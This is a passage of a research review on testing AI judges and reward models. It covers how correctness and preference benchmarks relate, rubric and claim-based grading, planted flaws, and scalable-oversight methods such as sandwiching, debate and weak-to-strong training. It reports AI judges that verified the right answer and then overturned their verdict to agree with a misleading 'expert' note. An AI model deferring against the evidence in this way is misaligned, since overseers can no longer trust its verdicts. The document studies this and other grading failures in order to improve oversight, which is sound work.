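| *Skywork-Reward-V2*: older reward models only | 8 | 0.25 |
| Zhang and colleagues: judges from other groups | 6 | −0.14 |

The high values of ρ come mostly from differences in model size and generation. In *J1*'s table, the four judges with 8 billion parameters score below the six larger ones on both halves of PPE. Six new Skywork models also beat all eight older reward models on both halves. Including the new models raises ρ from 0.25 to 0.86, but this doesn't help in choosing among the older ones. A single model can also lower ρ a great deal. OffsetBias ranks last of the eight older models on votes but second on correctness, and removing it raises their ρ from 0.25 to 0.65.

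Among the larger judges, those that are better at finding the correct answer agree with votes barely more often. The training described in *J1* raised a 70-billion-parameter Llama model's correctness score by 7.2 points but its agreement with votes by only 0.4. For the 8-billion-parameter model, the gains were 4.5 and 3.9 points. Five of the six larger judges agree with 65.6% to 66.3% of votes, although their correctness scores range from 65.7% to 72.9%. With about 10,000 votes, each agreement figure has a margin of error of about one point, so the order of these five on votes is largely chance.

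In Zhang and colleagues' comparison of six judges, the version of RM-R1 built on a reasoning model ranks first on correctness (70.7%) and last on preference (55.8%). The correlation between the two scores is slightly negative (ρ = −0.14), but with only six judges, that is compatible with a true value anywhere from about −0.85 to 0.75. The division of tasks into correctness and preference is also debatable. Zhang and colleagues count IFEval, whose instructions a program can check, as a preference task, while *J1* counts it as a correctness task. However, leaving out the instruction-following tasks doesn't change the order of the six judges.

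### Breadth and depth of reasoning

Zhang and colleagues also tested whether the two kinds of task need different kinds of reasoning. They trained several versions of Qwen3-8B-Base as judges. For breadth, they used examples in which a model wrote separate assessments of each pair of answers and merged them into one list of criteria, each with its own verdict. For depth, they used examples in which the model first solved the problem, then used its solution to judge the answers on at most three criteria. A mixed version learned from breadth examples on preference tasks and depth examples on correctness tasks. They then trained every version with reinforcement learning, rewarding verdicts that matched the labels.

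| Reasoning taught | Preference: first stage, after reinforcement | Correctness: first stage, after reinforcement |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 68.2%, 68.9% | 72.2%, 76.4% |
| Breadth | 69.3%, 71.0% | 70.2%, 71.5% |
| Depth | 65.9%, 71.0% | 72.8%, 77.7% |
| Mixed | 70.0%, 72.6% | 73.5%, 78.7% |

After the first stage, breadth helped on preference and hurt on correctness, while depth did the opposite. In one example, a user asks in Japanese whether Afghanistan is a puppet of Pakistan, and the judges compare an answer in Japanese with one in English. The breadth judge penalised the English answer for its language, while the depth judge focused on the history and chose it.

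This pattern is less clear after reinforcement learning, when the depth and breadth judges tie on preference. The tie depends on RM-Bench's chat questions, which Zhang and colleagues count as preference even though RM-Bench pairs right answers with wrong ones. On the other four benchmarks, the breadth judge leads by 71.2% to 69.9%. Both judges agree with Arena voters 66.0% of the time, yet they differ by six points on correctness.

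The mixed judge used the intended kind of reasoning for 73% of test cases after the first stage and 95% after reinforcement learning, although the reward depended only on its verdicts. This suggests that the two kinds of reasoning suit different labels. Many of the gaps in accuracy are only one or two points, but breadth falls further behind on correctness, which is hard to explain if judging is a single ability.

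### A test with creative writing

None of these comparisons limits its preference data to answers that are equally correct. Ying, Li and colleagues (2026) tried to do this in *Beyond Correctness* with WritingPreferenceBench, a set of 1,200 English and 600 Chinese pairs of texts in 51 categories, such as poems, scripts, eulogies and product reviews. Twenty models each wrote five texts per request, and an automatic filter removed about 15% of the texts for serious grammatical errors, factual inconsistencies or failure to follow the request. Eleven trained annotators scored texts from 0 to 3, where 1 meant formulaic and 3 meant original and fit to publish. A pair entered the set if at least two of three annotators preferred the same text, the scores differed by at least one point, and the texts had no other obvious difference, such as a large gap in length.

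Ying and colleagues tested seven reward models and 14 AI judges. They report an average accuracy of 52.7% for the four sequence-based reward models, which output only a number, and 53.9% for the judges, which had no special training for the task. They report 81.8% for reward models that write out their reasoning first. They conclude that current training mostly teaches models to detect errors, and that judging creative quality may require explicit reasoning.

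The 81.8% is not an average. It is the score of one reward model in one language.

| Reward model that reasons first | English | Chinese |
|---|---|---|
| RM-R1-DeepSeek-Qwen-7B | 56.8% | 50.3% |
| RM-R1-DeepSeek-Qwen-14B | 62.5% | 62.6% |
| RM-R1-Qwen2.5-7B | 81.8% | 73.3% |

The 52.7% averages both languages, and these three models average 64.6% on the same basis. The advantage is therefore about 12 points rather than 29, and it comes largely from one model. Reasoning can't be the whole explanation, because the two 7-billion-parameter models both reason first and differ by 25 points in English. Reasoning also didn't consistently help the 14 judges. OpenAI's o3, a reasoning model, scored 48.1% in English, while the best judge, Doubao-1.5-Pro, which is not a reasoning model, scored 68.7%.

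The set has other problems. Ying and colleagues describe the pairs as matched for length, but the preferred English texts average 1,450 words and the rejected ones 840, though the medians are closer, at 962 and 792. Two of the sequence-based reward models have identical English scores in all eight genres, which is almost certainly a copying error. The most striking evidence of instability, a range from 18.2% to 81.8%, comes from Chinese poetry. Nearly every score in that genre is a multiple of one eleventh, so it seems to contain only 11 pairs, and the two extremes are 2 and 9 correct answers.

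Ying and colleagues also contrast the 52.7% with scores of about 95% on RewardBench. Most of that 42-point gap reflects how easy RewardBench is. *Skywork-Reward-V2* reports that the two Skywork reward models in the study score only about 62% on PPE's correctness half.

Individual models still provide some evidence against the ranking hypothesis. DeepSeek-R1 is the best of the ten judges in *J1* on both halves of PPE, with 76.5% on correctness and 68.0% on votes, but it scores 49.3% on English writing and 52.0% on Chinese writing. So even a judge that agrees well with Arena votes may not judge creative writing well. Zhang and colleagues found that the 7-billion-parameter version of RM-R1 built on a reasoning model scored two points higher than its counterpart on correctness, while Ying and colleagues found that what appears to be the same version scored 25 points lower on English writing.

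### When the judge has been told what to expect

Open-ended tasks may also leave more room for a judge's expectations to influence its verdict. Brown, Pahwa and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Grounded but Not Immune* with agent judges, which can run code, query databases and inspect files before deciding whether another AI agent completed a task. Four judges assessed each task with and without a note, supposedly from an expert, that contradicted the judge's original verdict. The table shows how often the note overturned a correct verdict, pooled over the four judges.

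| Task being judged | What the judge can do to check | Right verdicts overturned |
|---|---|---|
| Answers based on web research | Search and read web pages | 21% |
| Code repairs (SWE-bench Verified) | Run tests | 22% |
| Command-line tasks | Run commands | 25% |
| File organisation | Inspect the files | 33% |
| Database changes | Query the database | 48% |

Brown and colleagues suggest that a prior belief sways a judge less when there is a narrow executable check, such as a set of tests, because the result plainly contradicts the false note. When evidence is scattered or incomplete, the judge has more freedom in what to check and how to weigh it. They call this interpretation qualitative and did not measure how verifiable each task was.

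Their figures only partly support the suggestion. Judges changed their verdicts on web research as rarely as on code repairs, and most often on database changes, which a query can often check. The tasks also differ in other ways. For example, Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote the code repairs and lost only 3% of its correct verdicts when it judged them. Automatic checks supplied the labels for all five sets, so the study doesn't show how often a note would produce a wrong verdict on a truly open-ended task.

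It does show that a judge able to check an answer can still give the wrong verdict. In one case, a judge confirmed that an agent had copied all 200 customer records into a database, then failed the agent because the expert's note said it had failed. A panel of three models found that in 75% of Claude Opus 4.7's harmful reversals, the judge had likewise reached the right conclusion and then deferred to the note. (The panel's classifications matched those of most human annotators in 74% of a sample.) Without a note, Opus was the most accurate of the four judges, at 76.3%. With notes that contradicted the truth, its accuracy fell to 47.0%, the lowest of the four. A ranking of judges tested without notes may therefore not hold when they are given misleading ones, even on the same tasks.

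### Why might a ranking fail to carry over?

One reason accuracy might not carry over is that the judge lacks the skill the open-ended task requires. A judge may be able to find the error in a calculation but be unable to tell a fresh poem from a formulaic one. If so, it should score close to 50% on poems, and training it on good examples should help.

Another possible explanation is that the two sets of labels measure different things. In that case, the judge can tell the poems apart but prefers qualities that the annotators didn't reward. Such a judge can score reliably below the 50% expected from guessing. On the 600 Chinese writing pairs, o3 scored 42.0%, about four standard errors below 50%. On English scripts, 13 of the 14 judges scored below 50%, although that genre seems to have only 23 pairs. These results suggest that the judges share a taste that differs from the annotators'. But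 Ying and colleagues don't mention randomising the order of the texts, so a preference for one position could also have contributed.

Automatic checks and human preferences can also measure different things within mathematics and code, where Spangher and colleagues found that people's choices depend partly on qualities the checks miss.

The labels may also be too noisy to show the true ranking. Suppose that judges' true accuracies on an open-ended task have a standard deviation of three points and that 30% of the labels are wrong at random. By the earlier formula for label errors, the spread shrinks by a factor of 1 − 2(0.3) = 0.4, to 1.2 points. A test with 600 pairs adds a sampling error of about two points to each score. If these sampling errors are independent, the correlation between true and measured accuracy is:

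1.2 / √(1.2² + 2²) ≈ 0.51

With a small set of pairs, the expected correlation would be only about 0.5 even if the judges ranked in the same order on both kinds of task. With 10,000 pairs, the sampling error falls to half a point and the expected correlation rises to 0.92. Random noise could therefore hide a real relationship in a small set. It could do so in a set as large as PPE's only if the judges' scores were as close together as those of the five in *J1*.

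Random errors in the labels are also a poor explanation for the low scores on creative writing. One reward model agreed with 81.8% of the English labels. Even a perfect judge would disagree with the wrong labels, so at most about 18% can be random errors. The 14 judges average 55.5% in English, and correcting for an 18% error rate raises their accuracy to only about 59%. This doesn't rule out systematic errors, though. If the annotators and the reward model both favoured longer texts, for example, they would often agree even where the longer text was worse.

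A developer can test which explanation applies by having several people independently label the same few hundred open-ended pairs. If the people often disagree with one another, the labels are noisy or tastes differ, and a judge's low score is weak evidence of a fault in the judge. If they agree with each other but not with the judge, the developer can add their criteria to the judge's instructions. Much higher agreement would then suggest that the judge had been applying a different standard, while little or no improvement would suggest that it lacks the skill.

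## Can open-ended answers be given correctness labels?

When a judge disagrees with people about short stories, it is hard to tell whether the judge is wrong. Correctness labels would remove much of this doubt, so researchers have tried to create them for answers that can't be checked with an answer key or a program test. They check an answer claim by claim, mark it against an expert's rubric, compare it with a reference answer, plant an error in it, or ask experts to compare finished pieces of work. All five methods depend on someone's view of what a good answer contains, but to very different degrees.

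### Checking one claim at a time

A long answer can be partly right, so a single label is too coarse. FActScore (Min et al., 2023) uses a language model to split an answer into "atomic facts" with one piece of information each, and checks each fact against a trusted source. The score is the share of facts that the source supports. FActScore was built for biographies, and *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* (2026) describes its fact extraction method as unusable elsewhere. SAFE (2024) covers other subjects. It uses a language model to split the answer, replace vague references such as "he" with names, drop claims irrelevant to the question, and search the web for evidence on the rest.

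The share of supported facts favours short answers, since a single true sentence scores 100%. SAFE therefore also measures recall. As *All Claims Are Equal, but Some Claims Are More Equal Than Others* (2025) explains, the researcher chooses a number K of supported facts that counts as complete. For an answer with S supported and N unsupported facts:

precision = S / (S + N)

recall = S / K, up to a maximum of 1

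If K is 20, an answer with nine true claims and one false one has a precision of 90% and a recall of 45%. But the researcher chooses K based on how much they think a good answer should contain, so recall reflects a preference about length.

These scores also give every claim the same weight. If an answer about a drug makes 20 claims and one is false, its precision is 95% whether the error is the year of approval or the daily dose. *VetScore* (2026), a checker for veterinary answers, weights claims by risk instead. This is sensible, but somebody has to decide how much each risk matters.

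Splitting an answer into claims can change its meaning. *CREDENCE* (2026) reports that FActScore-style splitting often produces too many claims and weakens qualifiers and attributions. "The manufacturer says the drug may cause drowsiness" could become "The drug causes drowsiness", which needs different evidence. The damage is sometimes small. *VetScore* found problems in 11 of the 120 segments it inspected, and correcting the faulty splits changed the affected scores by only 0.07 on average.

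A claim counts as supported only relative to a source, and support is not the same as accuracy. Agnoli, Barna and colleagues (2026), in *Does the Citation Matter?*, put 3,611 health questions to Google and used a classifier to check whether the pages cited in Google's AI-written summaries supported the statements attached to them. It found support for 47.1% of the statements it could score. In a sample of 100 that people had also checked, the classifier recognised 76.1% of the supported statements and 90.9% of the unsupported ones. Correcting for both error rates gives:

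(0.471 + 0.909 − 1) / (0.761 + 0.909 − 1) ≈ 0.57

The share of supported statements had almost no correlation (0.01) with how accurate and complete the summaries were by physicians' criteria. A statement can be true even if the page it cites doesn't contain it, or false even if the page supports it.

The worst mistake in using such checks to label answers is to pass a false claim as supported, and *EAVer* (2026) reports the rate of this error separately. Otherwise, claim checking measures something close to correctness, as long as the answer consists of claims. Advice such as "Talk to your sister before you call a lawyer" is neither supported nor contradicted by any web page. *ElementCheck* (2026) explains that VeriScore, a successor to SAFE, extracts only verifiable claims, so this kind of advice doesn't affect the score.

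### Scoring against a rubric

HealthBench, from OpenAI, covers advice as well as claims. It contains 5,000 realistic health conversations. For each one, physicians wrote criteria describing what the answer should or shouldn't contain, with each criterion worth between −10 and 10 points. GPT-4.1 checks which criteria an answer meets, and the score is the points earned divided by the maximum possible.

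One real criterion subtracts 8 points if an answer recommends a double dose of warfarin after a missed dose. Warfarin prevents blood clots, but too much can cause dangerous bleeding. The rest of this example is invented. A user writes, "I forgot my warfarin last night. Should I take two tablets tonight?" The answer reads, "No, take only your usual tablet at the usual time. Extra warfarin makes bleeding more likely. Missing one dose is common, so try not to worry."

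| Criterion | Points | Met? | Fact or value choice? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recommends a double dose after a missed one | −8 | No | Fact: doubling the dose is unsafe |
| States that extra warfarin raises the risk of bleeding | +5 | Yes | Fact |
| Tells the user to take the usual dose at the usual time | +7 | Yes | Fact, as far as medical guidance is settled |
| Advises the user to tell the clinic about the missed dose | +6 | No | Value choice: how much caution one missed dose deserves |
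| Asks how many doses the user has missed | +4 | No | Value choice: whether to ask before answering |
| Has a calm, reassuring tone | +3 | Yes | Value choice: manner |

The answer earns 15 of 25 points, or 60%, although nothing in it is false. It loses points for not mentioning the clinic and not asking about other missed doses. Those two criteria have the same form as the factual ones, and a grader can tell whether an answer meets them by reading it. But whether a good answer must meet them depends on how a physician weighs caution against brevity, and another physician might give them two points each or none. The number of points is a value choice even for the factual criteria, because pharmacology doesn't determine that the warning about bleeding is worth 5 points and the tone 3.

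Suppose a second answer meets all five positive criteria and adds that ibuprofen is fine for headaches. Ibuprofen makes bleeding more likely in people who take warfarin, but no criterion mentions it, so this answer scores 100%. A validation set that used these scores as labels would mark the more dangerous answer as better.

Actual rubrics mix facts and values in the same way. *Retrieval-Augmented Agentic Rubric Generation for Reliable Medical Response Evaluation* (2026) includes sample criteria for a model that writes rubrics. One, "Explicitly warns against alcohol use", is filed under accuracy and worth 10 points, while the correct dosage is worth 8. Giving the warning more weight than the correct dosage is a value judgment, even if the danger of alcohol is a fact.

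When Agnoli and colleagues scored Google's summaries on HealthBench, the summaries earned 54.2% of the points for accuracy. Of the lost points, 89% were for missing content and only 11% for stated errors, so "accuracy" here mostly measures whether a summary covers what physicians expected, rather than whether its statements are correct.

General criteria can also miss specific errors. Where physicians had included the criterion "no factually incorrect information", 93.4% of the summaries met it, but 28% of those that met it contained an inaccurate or harmful claim that physicians had listed in another criterion.

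### Does the grader agree with the physicians?

To validate GPT-4.1 as a grader, OpenAI used macro-F1 to measure how closely its verdicts on whether answers met the criteria matched those of physicians. The F1 for "met" combines the fraction of the grader's "met" verdicts that physicians agreed with and the fraction of physicians' "met" verdicts that the grader matched. Macro-F1 averages this with the F1 for "not met", so that the rarer verdict counts equally. In a sample of 3,000 cases, Agnoli and colleagues found a macro-F1 of 0.707 for GPT-4.1 against physicians and 0.681 for physicians against each other.

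Both figures are modest, because a grader that gave random verdicts with the right share of "met" would score about 0.5. The comparison also covers only 34 consensus criteria, which apply to many conversations. In Agnoli and colleagues' data, physicians wrote 85% of the criteria for a single conversation each, and the check didn't test the grader on those.

Specific criteria are probably easier to grade. In *Towards Conversational Medical AI with Eyes, Ears and a Voice* (2026), two different actors played the same patient. Doctors and AI systems ranked similarly with both actors when scored on narrow items written for that case, but not when rated on how clearly the participants explained things. *RubricsTree* (2026) reports that replacing broad principles with a tree of yes/no criteria raised κ between an automatic grader and experts from 0.431 to 0.787. But if graders agree that an answer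 mentions a clinic, for example, their agreement is not evidence that the answer should mention one.

*Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) estimates how much of the consensus rubric consists of value judgments. Three language models classified each criterion as factual, procedural or normative, and the majority label was normative for 70.3% of the criteria. The models agreed only moderately, so the figure is rough.

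Physicians disagreed in 22.5% of all HealthBench cases. They disagreed slightly more often on normative criteria, but the wording and length of the material explained only about 1% of the disagreement. Missing context or ambiguous phrasing in the question more than doubled the odds of disagreement, while genuine medical uncertainty made no detectable difference. Physicians therefore seem to share most of HealthBench's value judgments. That makes the rubric a better standard than one physician's taste, though its scores still combine correctness with professional preference.

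### Part marks in mathematics

Value choices also enter mathematics when markers give credit for partly correct work. For *RealMath-Eval*, Mao, Xu and colleagues (2026) collected 224 solutions by high-school students to 14 exam problems, and experts marked each one against a step-by-step rubric. Four AI judges marked the same solutions, using the problem, the reference solution and the rubric. They also marked 224 solutions that language models had written in the role of students.

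| Judge | Exact mark, student work | Off by 2 or more points, student work | Off by 2 or more points, model-written work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.5 Plus | 37.9% | 26.3% | 17.4% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 37.7% | 28.7% | 12.8% |
| GPT-5.2 | 33.9% | 41.1% | 26.9% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 25.9% | 48.7% | 43.4% |

A second person re-marked 50 of the student solutions, giving 82% of them exactly the same mark and never differing by two points or more. Fifty solutions are too few to rule out such differences between people, but enough to show that they are much rarer than the judges' errors. Current models may do better than these four, which date from late 2025 and early 2026.

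Mao and colleagues examined the 64 student solutions on which Gemini's mark was off by at least two points. In 26, the disagreement was about how severely to penalise an error, often because Gemini gave credit for work that followed a calculation slip. In another 20, it was too lenient about gaps in the logic, and in 18 it had trouble with skipped steps or unusual presentation. Whether a proof has a gap is a matter of correctness, but the number of points to deduct for it is a convention, so a judge could find every error and still give the wrong mark. However, the judges were given the rubric, so they failed to apply a written convention that two people applied almost identically.

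### Comparing with a reference answer

An expert can instead write a good answer for the judge to compare with the one it is marking. Giving judges the correct answer worked well in Sun and colleagues' tests on checkable questions, but for an open-ended question, the expert's answer is only one of many acceptable ones.

People also need reference answers to judge responses to such questions. In *No Free Labels*, Krumdick, Lovering and colleagues (2026) published human labels for models' answers to questions, many of them on finance and accounting. Annotators could choose "correct", "incorrect" or "not sure". One answer, on how to compute the standard deviation of a two-stock portfolio, got one "incorrect" and two "not sure" labels. A textbook formula settles this question, so the annotators evidently lacked knowledge that a reference answer would have supplied. Without the "not sure" option,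 they would have had to guess, and their guesses would have been recorded as labels.

Reference answers help less when the task is to build an argument. *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad, Based on AI Attempting the Exam* (Karp, Kubaszewska et al., 2025) tested three models on the qualifying exam for Poland's National Appeal Chamber, which decides disputes over public contracts. One part requires candidates to write a legal judgment in two hours. None of the models passed that part, and AI judges' marks often differed from the official committee's. Two sound judgments can be organised differently and rely on different provisions, so an AI judge with a reference answer still needs legal skill to decide which differences matter.

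Jiang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From Verifiable Dot to Reward Chain*, turn references into automatic checks that can serve as a training reward. A language model lists the key points of a reference and picks out keywords for each. A program then finds the longest sequence of keywords that appears in the same order in the reference and in the new answer. For each key point:

content score = length of the shared sequence / length of the longer keyword list

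The program averages this over the key points. A second set of programs checks style, such as length and formatting, and the reward is the average of the content and style scores.

A keyword match is weak evidence of correctness. Suppose the reference is "Do not double the dose; take your usual tablet tonight", with the keywords "double", "usual tablet" and "tonight". The answer "Double the dose by adding one to your usual tablet tonight" contains all three in order, so it gets full marks for content even though it gives the opposite advice.

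The method still trained models well, though the results don't show that open-ended answers became more correct. A 3-billion-parameter Qwen model trained with it averaged 31.1 on five open-ended benchmarks, compared with 28.8 when trained with a Skywork reward model. The biggest gains, 4.9 and 3.6 points, were on the two benchmarks that test whether a model follows precise instructions. The gains were 1.3 and 1.6 points on the two that compare a model's answers with those of another model.

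The reward that Jiang and colleagues call "verifiable" measures only how closely an answer resembles reference answers written by GPT-4o-mini. If experts wrote the references, the same reward would measure resemblance to the experts' answers, including the length and layout they happened to choose.

### Planting a known flaw

Wu and Aji, and later Feuer and colleagues, added flaws to good answers to test whether judges would detect them. Nobody has to evaluate the answers to label them, because the researcher knows which version has the flaw. The method also works for outputs other than text.

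*GoldiBench* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tests image editing. Real requests are vague ("warm it up for a cozy feel"), so Yang and colleagues apply a hidden list of settings to an image and use the result as the target. Before building the benchmark, they tested the AI judge of an older benchmark, PSBench, on 60 tasks. Run with five different models, the judge passed 84% of correct edits, but also 55% of edits at half the intended strength and 58% at triple strength.

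The triple-strength result is clearly a failure, because some of the images were visibly ruined. The half-strength result is less clear, because the PSBench judge doesn't see the intended image and a vague request doesn't specify how much warmth is enough. A half-strength edit could be a reasonable response. When Yang and colleagues showed the judge the intended image, it passed only 22% of the half-strength edits and 20% of the triple-strength ones, so much of the original error came from missing information.

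GoldiBench itself uses no judge. It measures how far an edit moves the colours from the starting image towards the target:

closeness = 1 − (difference between result and target) / (difference between start and target)

An edit passes if its closeness is at least 0.75 and the remaining difference is small. To test this rule, Yang and colleagues showed people and AI judges edits at known strengths. On 348 edits with a known answer, GPT-6.1 and Claude Opus 5.5, which also saw the target, were right 86% of the time and people 80%. People rejected 3 of 15 edits that reproduced the target exactly, so their verdicts contain errors too. Distance from the target can be measured objectively, but the passing threshold still depends on what people notice. The value that best matched people's verdicts was 0.71, with a plausible range from 0.60 to 0.83.

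*When Rubrics Fail* (Farrow, Li and colleagues, 2026) planted errors in medical answers to test rubrics such as HealthBench's. OpenAI's o3 wrote the original answers. Two models then chose which of 13 types of error, such as a wrong dose or a missed drug interaction, could apply to each answer, and another model inserted a single error without changing the rest of the text. The original and altered answers often received the same rubric score. In one example, a dose a hundred times too high made almost no difference to the score.

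In a separate test on 490 pairs of correct and false medical answers, criteria about specific facts contributed most to telling them apart. With detailed rubrics, the correct answer outscored the hardest false ones at a rate of 0.792, where ties count as half and 0.5 means the rubrics can't distinguish the answers. Without the fact-checking criteria, the rate fell to 0.662, and the share of ties rose from 3.6% to 39%. Adding criteria for known types of error helped, but someone has to predict those errors, and the new criteria also flagged some of the original answers.

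The label in a planted pair reliably shows which version was altered, but less reliably shows whether the change matters. Twelve clinical reviewers examined 117 of the altered answers, with two reviewers for each. In 80.3% of their reviews, they judged that the error would change a diagnosis or treatment, but the two reviewers agreed on only 69.2% of the pairs. Some of the error types are partly matters of professional judgment. For example, Farrow and colleagues count it as an error to send a patient with a probable tension headache to an emergency department, but a more cautious doctor might do that.

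Planted flaws may also be easier to find than natural ones. The *RealMath-Eval* judges made fewer severe errors when grading work by models imitating students than when grading work by real students. A judge that catches most planted flaws could therefore do noticeably worse on natural ones.

### Comparing whole pieces of work

For *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), OpenAI asked experts which piece of work they preferred instead of using separate criteria. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience wrote 1,320 tasks based on their own work in 44 occupations. The tasks take an expert seven hours on average. On a subset of 220, other experts in the same occupation compared unlabelled work by models and people. A comparison took them over an hour.

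The label still records a preference, although a professional who spends an hour on two spreadsheets will catch errors that a visitor to a voting site would miss. Patwardhan and colleagues note that the experts often consider structure, style, format and aesthetics as well as correctness. Claude Opus 4.1 was particularly strong on appearance and did best overall, matching or beating the human work in 47.6% of comparisons, but GPT-5 was stronger on accuracy.

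The experts also wrote down their reasons, which partly separates correctness from presentation. GPT-5 lost mainly because of formatting errors, and the other leading models mostly because they hadn't followed the instructions. Prompting GPT-5 to check its layout and calculations raised its win rate by five percentage points, but this gain doesn't show how much the experts cared about layout alone.

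OpenAI trained an automated grader to imitate these comparisons. It agrees with experts 66% of the time, and experts agree with each other 71% of the time. The five-point gap understates the difference in skill if there is a right answer to each comparison. Suppose that ties are left out, that each expert finds the better work with probability x, and that their mistakes are independent. The earlier formula for label errors then becomes:

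x² + (1 − x)² = 0.71

This gives x ≈ 0.82, so an expert's label is wrong about 18% of the time. After the earlier correction for label errors, the grader's accuracy is about 75%, seven points below an expert's. A perfect grader would agree with a single expert 82% of the time, so a grader's agreement with an expert can exceed the 71% agreement between experts.

The calculation doesn't hold if experts disagree because they want different things, such as different layouts for the same correct figures. The 71% doesn't show how many disagreements are of this kind. Reading the reasons experts wrote where they disagreed would give a better idea.

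## How can judges be tested where people cannot check the answer?

The experts who compared work for GDPval sometimes disagreed, but each could have done the work themselves. Other answers are too hard for anyone available to check, such as a long proof in a narrow field or a safety analysis by a model that knows more than its reviewers. Scalable oversight is the attempt to supervise models that produce such answers. Researchers might have two models argue in front of a person, or split a question into parts that a person can check. These methods are hard to test because researchers cannot count how often a method leads to the right answer if nobody knows what it is.

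### Hiding the answer from the judge

Researchers usually simulate this situation using questions with known answers. They hide the answers from a judge, either a person or a weak model, who can't work them out, and test whether the oversight method leads the judge to the correct answers.

Cotra proposed a version of this in *The case for aligning narrowly superhuman models* (2021). It is called sandwiching because the model's ability lies between that of two groups of people. Suppose a model knows more medicine than lay people but less than doctors. The lay people try to get correct advice from it without help from doctors, and the doctors then mark the result. If the advice is good, the lay people have successfully supervised a model that knows more than they do.

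Bowman and colleagues tried the idea in 2022, in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*. With help from an unreliable chatbot, participants answered multiple-choice exam questions and questions about long passages they had little time to read. The researchers used answer keys in place of the doctors to check their responses. Participants with the chatbot did substantially better than either the chatbot alone or people without it.

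Leike (2023), in *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks*, asks for test tasks that are real, are too hard for people to judge, and have a known answer. No task can fully meet both of the last two conditions, since someone must have established the answer, so in practice the tasks are ones that are too hard for the people in the experiment.

### Two debaters and a judge

In a debate, two copies of a strong model defend opposite answers and a weaker judge picks one. The hope is that a lie is harder to defend than to expose. Khan and colleagues tested debate in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024), using questions about stories that the debaters could read and the judges could not. Debaters could quote the story, and a program marked which quotations were genuine.

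Human judges chose the right one of two answers 60% of the time with no help, 78% after a single model argued for one answer (the wrong one half the time), and 88% after a debate. Model judges were right 48% of the time with no help and 76% after a debate. Selecting debaters for persuasiveness also made human judges more accurate. This is encouraging, because training might be expected to make the debater arguing for the wrong answer more effective.

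Researchers often express such results as the performance gap recovered, or PGR:

PGR = (accuracy with the method − accuracy without it) / (ceiling − accuracy without it)

Assuming that judges who had read the story would always be right, the debate closed 70% of the gap in accuracy ((88 − 60) / (100 − 60)), and the single model closed 45%.

*On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton et al., 2024) used only models as judges but added mathematics, programming, logic and questions about images. Debate beat a single advisor on every kind of task when the advisor had to defend a randomly assigned answer. Debate also beat having the judge answer alone when the judge couldn't see the text, but the results were mixed when the judge had the same information as the debaters.

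The models in these experiments are old, and newer ones may debate and judge better. The difference between tasks matters more than the exact scores, because it suggests that debate is a good way to give the judge information it lacks. It is less clear that debate helps when the judge has all the information but can't follow the reasoning.

### Learning from a weaker supervisor

Another approach, called weak-to-strong generalisation, is to train a strong model on a weak supervisor's labels and hope that it learns what the supervisor was trying to label, not the supervisor's mistakes. *When In-Distribution Gains Fail* (Le, Cao et al., 2026) applied this to reward models and tested whether the results carried over to new data.

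The researchers used three preference data sets about helpfulness and three about harmlessness. They trained a small reward model, with 1 to 1.7 billion parameters, on half of one data set with its original labels. The reward model then labelled the other half, and they trained an 8-billion-parameter student only on those labels. They tested each student on held-out pairs from the same data set and on the other two sets in its category, and compared the student with models of the same size trained on original labels.

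| Training method | Shortfall on the same data set | Shortfall on other data sets | Part of that due to weak labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain training on weak labels | 1.01 | 6.37 | 1.15 |
| Extra reward for confident predictions | 1.56 | 6.27 | 1.05 |
| SEAM (the strong model helps to annotate) | 8.73 | 8.05 | 2.83 |
| ANCHOR (the new method) | −0.11 | 5.45 | 0.23 |

(Average shortfalls in percentage points.)

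ANCHOR penalises the student when its internal representations drift far from those it had before this training. It gives the best overall results, though not in every case. One student trained with it scored 0.33 points higher than its supervisor on its own data set but 2.61 points lower on another.

Students with plain training still beat their supervisors on new data, although the title suggests that their gains disappear there. On average, they were ahead by 1.2 points on the same data set and by 2.4 points on the others, where they won 22 of 24 tests. They were less accurate, though, than a model trained on the right data. Subtracting the last column from the one before it leaves 5.22 points for all four methods, which is evidently what a student would lose on new data even if it had learned from the original labels. Most of the shortfall therefore comes from the change of data set,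 and better supervision on the old one wouldn't remove it.

This result is a warning for anyone who validates a judge on one kind of task and uses it on another, but its cause is uncertain. The data sets differ in prompts, answers and instructions to annotators, and Le and colleagues acknowledge that they can't separate the effects of these differences. If two groups of annotators want different things, no judge can agree fully with both. All the labels record preferences, so the study also doesn't show whether a judge's ability to find errors transfers better or worse than its ability to predict preferences.

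The study also shows that PGR can be misleading when the gap is tiny. One method recovered 1,537.5% of the gap on PKU-SafeRLHF, a harmlessness data set, but the gap was only about 0.08 points, so the student had gained about 1.2 points.

### From known answers to unknown ones

These experiments are supposed to justify using a method where nobody knows the answer. The argument has three steps:

1. When researchers hide a known answer, the method usually leads the judge to it.
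2. Questions with unknown answers are hard for the judge in the same way.
3. So the method will usually lead the judge to the truth on those questions too.

The evidence for the first step is good when the judge lacks a text and weaker otherwise. The assumption that the difficulty is the same has much less support. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) point out in *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* that nobody can measure this kind of generalisation directly without a way to assess performance on the real task, which is missing here.

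Indirect evidence suggests that the difficulty often differs. A missing text is an unusually easy problem to fix. *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak, 2026) tested three judges with and without the source that an answer was supposed to be faithful to. On a scale where 0.5 is chance, the judges scored 0.565 to 0.587 without the source and 0.775 to 0.795 with it. The worst judge with the source did far better than the best one without it, although the most expensive judge cost 10 to 17 times as much as the cheapest. In another test, a judge given only the most relevant 11% of the source found 98% as many errors as it did with the full text.

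A few genuine quotations are useful to a judge who can't see the story, partly because they supply text the judge lacks. A mathematician judging a difficult proof already has every line of it. A debater can point her to the suspicious step, but she still has to work out whether it is wrong.

Bowkis and colleagues borrow another distinction from Leike, between crisp and fuzzy tasks. A crisp task, such as proving a theorem, has clear criteria for success, and experts reliably agree on whether they have been met. A fuzzy task, such as deciding what a research paper implies, lacks clear criteria, and reasonable experts may disagree. Some fuzzy tasks are still easy to supervise. Few people could define exactly what makes a picture show a bus, but almost anyone can check whether it does. The worrying tasks are the fuzzy ones on which human judgment is also systematically wrong.

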